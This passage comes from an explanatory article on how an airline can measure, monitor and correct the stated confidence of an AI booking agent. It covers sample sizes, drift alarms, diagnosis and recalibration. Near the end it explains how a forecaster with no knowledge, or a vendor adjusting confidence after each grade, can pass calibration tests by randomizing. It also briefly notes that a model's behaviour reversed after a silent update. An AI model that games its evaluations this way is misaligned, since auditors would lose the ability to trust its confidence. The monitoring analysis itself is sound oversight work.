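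These results concern learning a new predictor that is calibrated on every group. The airline already has an agent and wants to audit it, which is easier. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, calculate how many samples make the measured gaps close to the true ones in every large enough group at once. For a single fixed predictor, their bound is proportional to

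log(number of groups) / (ε² · γ · ψ)

where γ is the smallest group's share of the tasks and ψ is the smallest share of that group's tasks at any confidence level of interest. Halving ε takes four times as many tasks, as it does for an average gap, and adding groups costs little.

The shares γ and ψ matter more. If group bookings make up 5% of tasks and the agent states 90% on 40% of them, only one task in 50 is a group booking at 90%. Collecting 139 of these from a random sample takes about 6,950 graded tasks. The airline can reduce this number by choosing which tasks to grade by category and stated confidence, or by testing the average gap in each category instead of the gap at every confidence level within it.

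### Fixed categories and categories found by searching

The corrections above count the categories the airline tests. If the airline looks through the failures before defining a category around them, it has in effect tested every category it might have defined. Ten yes-or-no facts about a task, such as whether it involves a child or a partner airline, give 20 categories based on one fact and 180 based on two. With a Bonferroni correction for all 200, detecting a 10-point gap at 90% takes about 191 tasks per category.

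The airline should therefore write down its categories before grading begins, and separate tasks only where it would act differently on the results. Merging two kinds of rebooking that it would handle the same way saves data. It should also set a minimum size for each category. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical models, flags groups that are too small instead of testing them, and reports the smallest difference it could have detected. It does not treat a lack of evidence in a small group as proof that the group is fine.

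Searching is still useful because nobody can list every possible fault in advance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests whether a model performs well enough in every subgroup above a minimum size, and lets the auditor choose new cases in response to earlier ones. The test can detect that some subgroup is failing without identifying the worst one. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a test for miscalibration that covers all the subgroups in the audit data and uses running totals, as a CUSUM chart does. According to the paper, other methods with comparable guarantees typically need tens of thousands of samples or more.

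The airline can judge a finding on the same data that produced it by simulating the entire search. *Unsupervised dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles* (2026) does this for groups of patients who seem to respond differently to a treatment. It generates data with no such differences, runs the full search on each simulated dataset and sets the threshold from the results. The airline can simulate a calibrated agent's outcomes, as it would for the debiased error, then run the search on each simulation and record how miscalibrated the worst category appears. Unlike a Bonferroni threshold, the resulting threshold accounts for how much the categories overlap.

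Testing on fresh data makes this unnecessary. The airline can search its old tasks freely, write down the one category that looks worst, and test it only on tasks graded afterwards. The usual threshold then applies, and detecting a 10-point gap takes 69 new tasks in that category. The old tasks can't count towards the 69 because they include the bad luck that made the category stand out.

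## What an alarm or a quiet monitor shows, and what to do next

A monitor's false-alarm rate is the chance of an alarm when the agent is calibrated. After an alarm, the airline wants to know the chance that the agent is miscalibrated, which also depends on how common miscalibration is.

### How far to believe an alarm

Suppose 20% of deployments drift within a year, the monitor catches 80% of them, and its false-alarm rate over the whole deployment is 5%. Of 100 deployments, 20 drift, and 16 of those raise an alarm. The other 80 stay calibrated, but 4 of them raise an alarm anyway. So 16 of the 20 alarms are right, or 80%. In odds, the calculation is

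odds that an alarm is right = odds of drift × power / false-alarm rate

which gives 1/4 × 0.80/0.05 = 4, or 4 to 1.

If the airline instead runs a 5% test on a fresh batch every day, almost every deployment will raise an alarm within the year, whether or not it drifts. The probability of drift after an alarm is then about 20%, the same as the airline would have estimated without a monitor.

The charts for 20 graded tasks a day lie between these extremes. The one that signals at 48 has a 62% chance of a false alarm in a year. If it also catches every drift, 29% of the deployments with an alarm have drifted, compared with 84% for the chart that signals at 75. The more sensitive chart can still be the better choice if an investigation takes an afternoon and a missed fault is expensive.

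The 20% is a guess, and the chance that an alarm is right depends heavily on it. With the original monitor, an alarm is right 46% of the time if 5% of deployments drift, and 94% of the time if half do. An alarm the week after a model update, when drift is more likely, is therefore more likely to be right than one in a month without an update.

### How far to believe silence

With the original monitor, 80 of the 100 deployments stay quiet, and 4 of those have drifted, so a quiet monitor lowers the chance of drift from 20% to 5%. A single test on ten graded tasks detects a 10-point gap only 12% of the time, so no alarm from that test lowers the chance only to 18%.

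Reporting the largest gap that the data still allow is more useful. In each row of this table, the agent states 90% confidence and succeeds on exactly 90% of its graded tasks. The limits are exact, one-sided 95% confidence limits.

| Graded tasks | Failures | Lowest success rate not ruled out | Largest gap not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 72% | 18 points |
| 100 | 10 | 84% | 6 points |
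| 500 | 50 | 87.5% | 2.5 points |

Only the record of 500 tasks rules out a success rate below 85%, the airline's break-even point for skipping checks. These limits hold if the airline reviews the record once, on a date chosen in advance. An airline that reviews the record after every task can instead keep a separate running product of e-values against each possible success rate, and rule out a rate once its product reaches 20.

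### Where to look first

When the chart signals, Franck and colleagues advise against refitting the agent's confidence to recent data and carrying on, because it is usually important to know why the predictions stopped matching the outcomes. The most efficient order is to check the grading first, then how the airline asks for confidence, the model version and the task mix, before concluding that the agent has become worse at judging its own work. The early checks take little effort, and an undetected change in grading would spoil every later comparison.

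To check the grading, one careful person can regrade a random sample of tasks from before and after the estimated start of the fault, without knowing which are which. If the difference between the two periods disappears, the grading changed rather than the agent.

Small changes in how a prompt asks for confidence can change the number a model gives. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried seven versions of the request, which varied the scale, the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") and the use of verbal categories. On the paper's stability score, stated confidence reached 0.986 when only the prompt for the answer varied, and 0.913 when the request for confidence varied. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the models' tendency to repeat a few round numbers depends on the scale they are given. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites a finding that a chat model's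 confidence in an answer drops when the prompt presents the answer as the user's instead of the model's own.

*Look It Up* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It tested two equivalent wordings on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet with 100 queries, and confidences under the two wordings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. But a correlation can't reveal a uniform shift. If the new wording added 5 points to every confidence, the correlation would be perfect and the agent would be 5 points more overconfident.

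The airline can test for this without grading anything. It takes 50 stored transcripts of finished tasks and asks the agent for its confidence on each, once the old way and once the new way. If the difference between the two answers has a standard deviation of 5 points across tasks, the average difference has a standard error of only 0.7 points.

The model may have changed without the airline's knowledge. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that providers often change deployed systems without telling users. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible changes, including further training, model compression, new system prompts and requests routed to misconfigured servers. Even if the airline pays for a fixed version, the provider may still change the software, the hardware or the model behind it, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). *A Calibrated Instrument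 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

*RADE* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of requests after each update and estimating

D = Pr(the new version's outcome differs from the old version's)

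where the outcome might be to answer, decline or pass the request to a person. This needs a baseline, because a model can disagree with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument* quotes self-disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for earlier GPT models. Against a baseline of 7%, 8 changed outcomes in 100 would be unremarkable, while 20 would be strong evidence of a change. An agent that works in many steps probably varies more, so the airline should run the set twice on one day to find its own baseline. D also misses changes in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same, so *RADE* pairs it with grading for correctness.

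### A harder task mix or worse calibration

If the grading, the request and the model are all unchanged, the airline can compare the gap within each kind of task before and after the alarm. Suppose the agent always states 90%, and a storm has raised the share of rebookings:

| Kind of task | Share before | Share after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 67% | 50% | −5 | −5 |
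| Rebookings | 33% | 50% | +10 | +17 |
| All tasks | | | 0 | +6 |

The change in the overall gap splits exactly into two sums over the kinds of task:

change from task mix = Σ (new share − old share) · old gap

change from calibration = Σ new share · (new gap − old gap)

The change in task mix accounts for −0.17 × (−5) + 0.17 × 10 = 2.5 points, and worse calibration on rebookings accounts for 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 points. The task mix may return to normal when the storm passes, but someone needs to find out what went wrong with rebookings.

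*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) makes a similar split for models with many inputs. It compares outcomes only on kinds of case that occur both before and after the shift, since a new kind of task has no earlier gap to compare with. If the agent has just started to handle hotel bookings, those bookings belong in a separate row.

This diagnosis takes much more data than the alarm did. To confirm that the success rate on rebookings fell from 80% to 73%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the airline needs about 450 graded rebookings from each period. A fall from 80% to 60% would take about 64 from each. With a few dozen tasks, the airline can use the split to choose which transcripts to read, but can conclude very little from it.

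The table can also mislead if its categories are too broad. If the storm brought more rebookings with partner airlines, which were always harder, the table would show worse calibration on rebookings even though only the mix of rebookings had changed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests such explanations subgroup by subgroup. It accepts an explanation if it accounts for the change in every large enough subgroup, within a tolerance set to ignore differences too small to matter.

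### Recalibrating after an alarm

Once the airline knows the cause and has decided to keep the agent, it can correct the stated confidence. The usual method, logistic recalibration, estimates the shift d and scale c of the odds function from graded tasks. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) does this separately for each group of patients, and the airline could do it for rebookings alone. The fit should use log-odds, because *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) found in simulations that fitting on raw probabilities severely underestimated the success rate of the cases most likely to succeed.

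If an agent always states 90%, only the shift can be fitted, which means estimating a single success rate. If the true rate is 80%, estimating it to within 5 points either way takes 246 tasks. Fitting the scale, c, requires varied confidences and far more tasks. Suppose the agent is calibrated and states 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% equally often. With 200 tasks, the 95% interval for c would run from about 0.4 to 1.6, which covers everything from badly exaggerated to badly understated confidence. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 either side of 1 takes about 1,650 tasks. Franck and colleagues used 2,500 images to fit both parameters. With a few hundred tasks, the airline should therefore fit the shift and leave the scale at 1.

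The tasks that set off the alarm are the wrong ones for estimating the size of the gap, because the alarm tends to sound when bad luck has added to the real gap. If the running product with a rival of 80% reaches 20 at the 20th task, the agent must have failed at least 7 times, an apparent gap of 25 points. If it reaches 20 at the 50th task, the agent must have failed 11 times, an apparent gap of 12 points. When the true gap is 10 points, half of all alarms come within about 53 tasks, and all of those overstate the gap. A false alarm at the 50th task also shows a gap of 12 points, which is entirely due to luck.

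CUSUM charts make this worse, because the stretch from the last zero to the alarm both begins and ends with a failure. If the chart that signals at 48 takes 60 tasks to reach that level from its last zero, at least 16 of those tasks failed, an apparent gap of 17 points.

Tasks graded after the alarm don't have this problem. To collect them, the airline can have people check every task with a stated confidence of 90%, since each check also supplies a grade. If the success rate on these tasks is 80%, checking saves money, because a check costs $3 and an unchecked task costs $4 on average (a 20% chance of a $20 mistake).

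Monitoring then has to restart from zero on the corrected confidences, using tasks that were not used to fit the correction, because the average gap on the fitting tasks is zero by construction. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes the same step for hospital systems, where staff choose a new reference set after an audit and measure later changes against it.

A correction fitted on 246 tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the corrected confidence will usually be slightly wrong from the start. If an agent states 90% confidence, a leftover error of 2 points makes the chart that signals at 48 go off after ten weeks on average instead of a year. The airline should either fit the correction on more tasks or set the monitor to ignore gaps of a few points.

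Each restarted product also adds a new 5% chance of a false alarm. To keep the total below 5%, the airline can allow the first monitor a 2.5% chance and halve it for each later one, which means thresholds of 40, 80, 160 and so on. Each doubling of the threshold delays detection of a 10-point gap by about 16 tasks.

### A clear gap and a gap that matters

If an agent states 90% confidence and succeeds on 88% of 5,000 graded tasks, its success rate is nearly five standard errors below its stated confidence. But mistakes cost the airline an average of $2.40 per unchecked task, less than the $3 check, so the airline should keep skipping checks. If the success rate is 80%, mistakes cost $4 per task, and skipping the check loses the airline an average of $1. Underconfidence can also be expensive. If an agent states 80% and succeeds on 95%, the airline spends $3 on a check that prevents an average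 of $1 in mistakes.

These losses are a form of calibration error. Every decision of this kind defines its own way of scoring forecasts. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that the calibration error under that score equals the regret, which is how much more the user would have gained by acting on the actual success rate at each stated confidence. It also shows that if the ordinary squared calibration error shrinks to zero, so does the regret for every decision with bounded stakes. An airline can therefore aim for good calibration in general if it doesn't yet know how it will use the confidence, but once it knows, it should test for the gap that would change its decision.

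By the sample-size formula, it takes 69 tasks to show that an agent with an 80% success rate falls short of its stated 90%, but 342 tasks to show that it falls below the 85% break-even point.

### Calibrated but useless for choosing what to check

An agent that states its average success rate on every task passes every calibration test described so far, provided its success rate doesn't vary between the categories tested. Suppose agent A always states 90%, while agent B states 98% on 80% of its tasks and 58% on the rest. Both are calibrated and succeed on 90% of their tasks. With agent A, the airline checks nothing and loses an average of $2 a task to mistakes. With agent B, it checks the tasks where the agent states 58%, and its total cost falls to $0.92 a task.

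Agent A lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Agent A scores 0.50, the same as guessing, and agent B scores 0.86. The precision of an AUROC estimate depends mainly on the number of failures. For 100 of agent B's tasks, of which about ten fail, the standard error is 0.06.

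Calibration can improve a great deal without much gain in discrimination. When Hathidara cut the ECE of a small agent from 42 points to below 12, much of the gain came from lowering the agent's average confidence towards its low success rate. Average confidence over all steps fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, and only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would have had an ECE near zero. The AUROC over the first three steps rose more modestly, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Barkan and colleagues similarly found that overconfidence was shrinking among the Claude models, but most of them had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

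Logistic recalibration can't improve the AUROC because, as *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out, it leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, and the AUROC depends only on that ranking.

### A forecaster who knows nothing can pass

Even a long calibration test can't show that a forecaster knows the subject. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that someone with no knowledge of the subject can make forecasts that are calibrated in the long run, whatever the outcomes. In their game, the forecaster states a probability each day, and an opponent, Nature, chooses the outcomes to make the forecasts look bad.

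If the forecaster can't randomize, Nature can make every forecast wrong by at least 50 points by making the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and preventing it otherwise. Randomizing prevents this, because Nature then has to choose the outcome before it knows the forecast.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that a forecaster who randomizes can do well against any strategy Nature uses. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including any randomizing of its own. The forecaster could then work out the true probability for each day and round it to the nearest value on a fine grid, and the resulting forecasts would be well calibrated. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to each of Nature's strategies. The minimax theorem for zero-sum games then guarantees that a single randomized strategy does well against all of them.

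For example, one such strategy applies when it has rained slightly more than 70% of the time on days with a forecast of 70%, and slightly less than 71% of the time on days with a forecast of 71%. The forecaster picks between the two forecasts at random. Rain tends to improve the record at 71%, and a dry day tends to improve the record at 70%. With suitable odds between the two, the errors stay small compared with the number of days, even though the forecaster uses only past forecasts and outcomes.

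Tests of properties other than calibration have the same problem. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Sandroni about tests that reach a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts. If such a test has, say, a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then a forecaster who knows nothing can use a randomized strategy that has the same chance of passing. Later work extended this result to tests that can reject at any time, including those based on the running product of e-values.

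The result assumes that the forecaster knows the test, sees each outcome before the next forecast and can randomize in private. A vendor who adjusts the agent's confidence after every grade could follow such a strategy, but an agent that never learns its grades can't. Even then, the airline wouldn't be deceived about calibration, because the stated confidences would match the success rates. But that match wouldn't be evidence that the agent can tell which tasks went wrong. The strategy may also be impractical. Foster and Vohra describe a simple test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which no known method can do efficiently on an ordinary computer.

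### Comparing forecasters

One reply is to test several forecasters together. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a cross-calibration test, which checks each forecaster separately on every combination of forecasts. The airline could have a second model review each task and give its own confidence. On tasks where the agent's confidence is 90% and the reviewer's is 70%, the success rate can't match both. If one of them is right, about 25 such tasks are usually enough to tell which. But two forecasters with five confidence values each create 25 groups, many of them with very few tasks.

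Feinberg and Stewart study a test for multiple forecasters and prove that one who knows the true probabilities always passes in the long run. If such a forecaster is present, an ignorant one fails for all but a small set of possible processes, in a technical sense of "small". If nobody knows the truth, a stricter version of the test still fails all but one of the forecasters, except on a similarly small set of outcomes. That guarantee requires the forecasters to randomize independently, which is doubtful for two copies of the same model. The stricter version can also fail a genuine expert. The time needed is finite but may have no fixed limit.

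An alternative test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein does have a fixed limit when one of two forecasters is informed. It multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened and compares the two products. The ratio of these products is the running product of e-values, with one forecaster's confidence as the rival to the other's. But if both forecasters are uninformed, the test still ranks one above the other.

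The other reply is to use a proper scoring rule, one that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. The most common is the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate it with a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who alternates between 100% and 0% and one who always says 50% are both calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The score splits into two parts:

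Brier score = calibration error (squared) + refinement

Refinement is the average variance of outcomes among tasks with the same stated confidence, so it is low when the forecaster separates likely successes from likely failures well. Agent A has a Brier score of 0.090 and agent B has 0.064, all of it refinement. Detecting this difference with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power takes about 210 tasks if both agents state their confidence on the same tasks.

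Foster and Hart also prove that a forecaster can become calibrated without losing this skill. In the long run, replacing each stated confidence with the success rate so far on tasks with that confidence lowers the Brier score by at least the squared calibration error. This holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

A Brier score can't validate a single agent, as Foster and Vohra point out, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the tasks are. A score of 0.090 is perfect if every task really has a 90% chance of success, but poor if the tasks allowed a score as low as agent B's. The airline therefore needs a baseline. If refunds succeed 95% of the time, rebookings 80%, and two-thirds of tasks are refunds, a clerk who states the matching rate for each task without looking at the agent's work scores 0.085. If the agent can't beat the clerk, its confidence is no better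 than the type of task as a guide to which tasks to check. This could happen, since Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.
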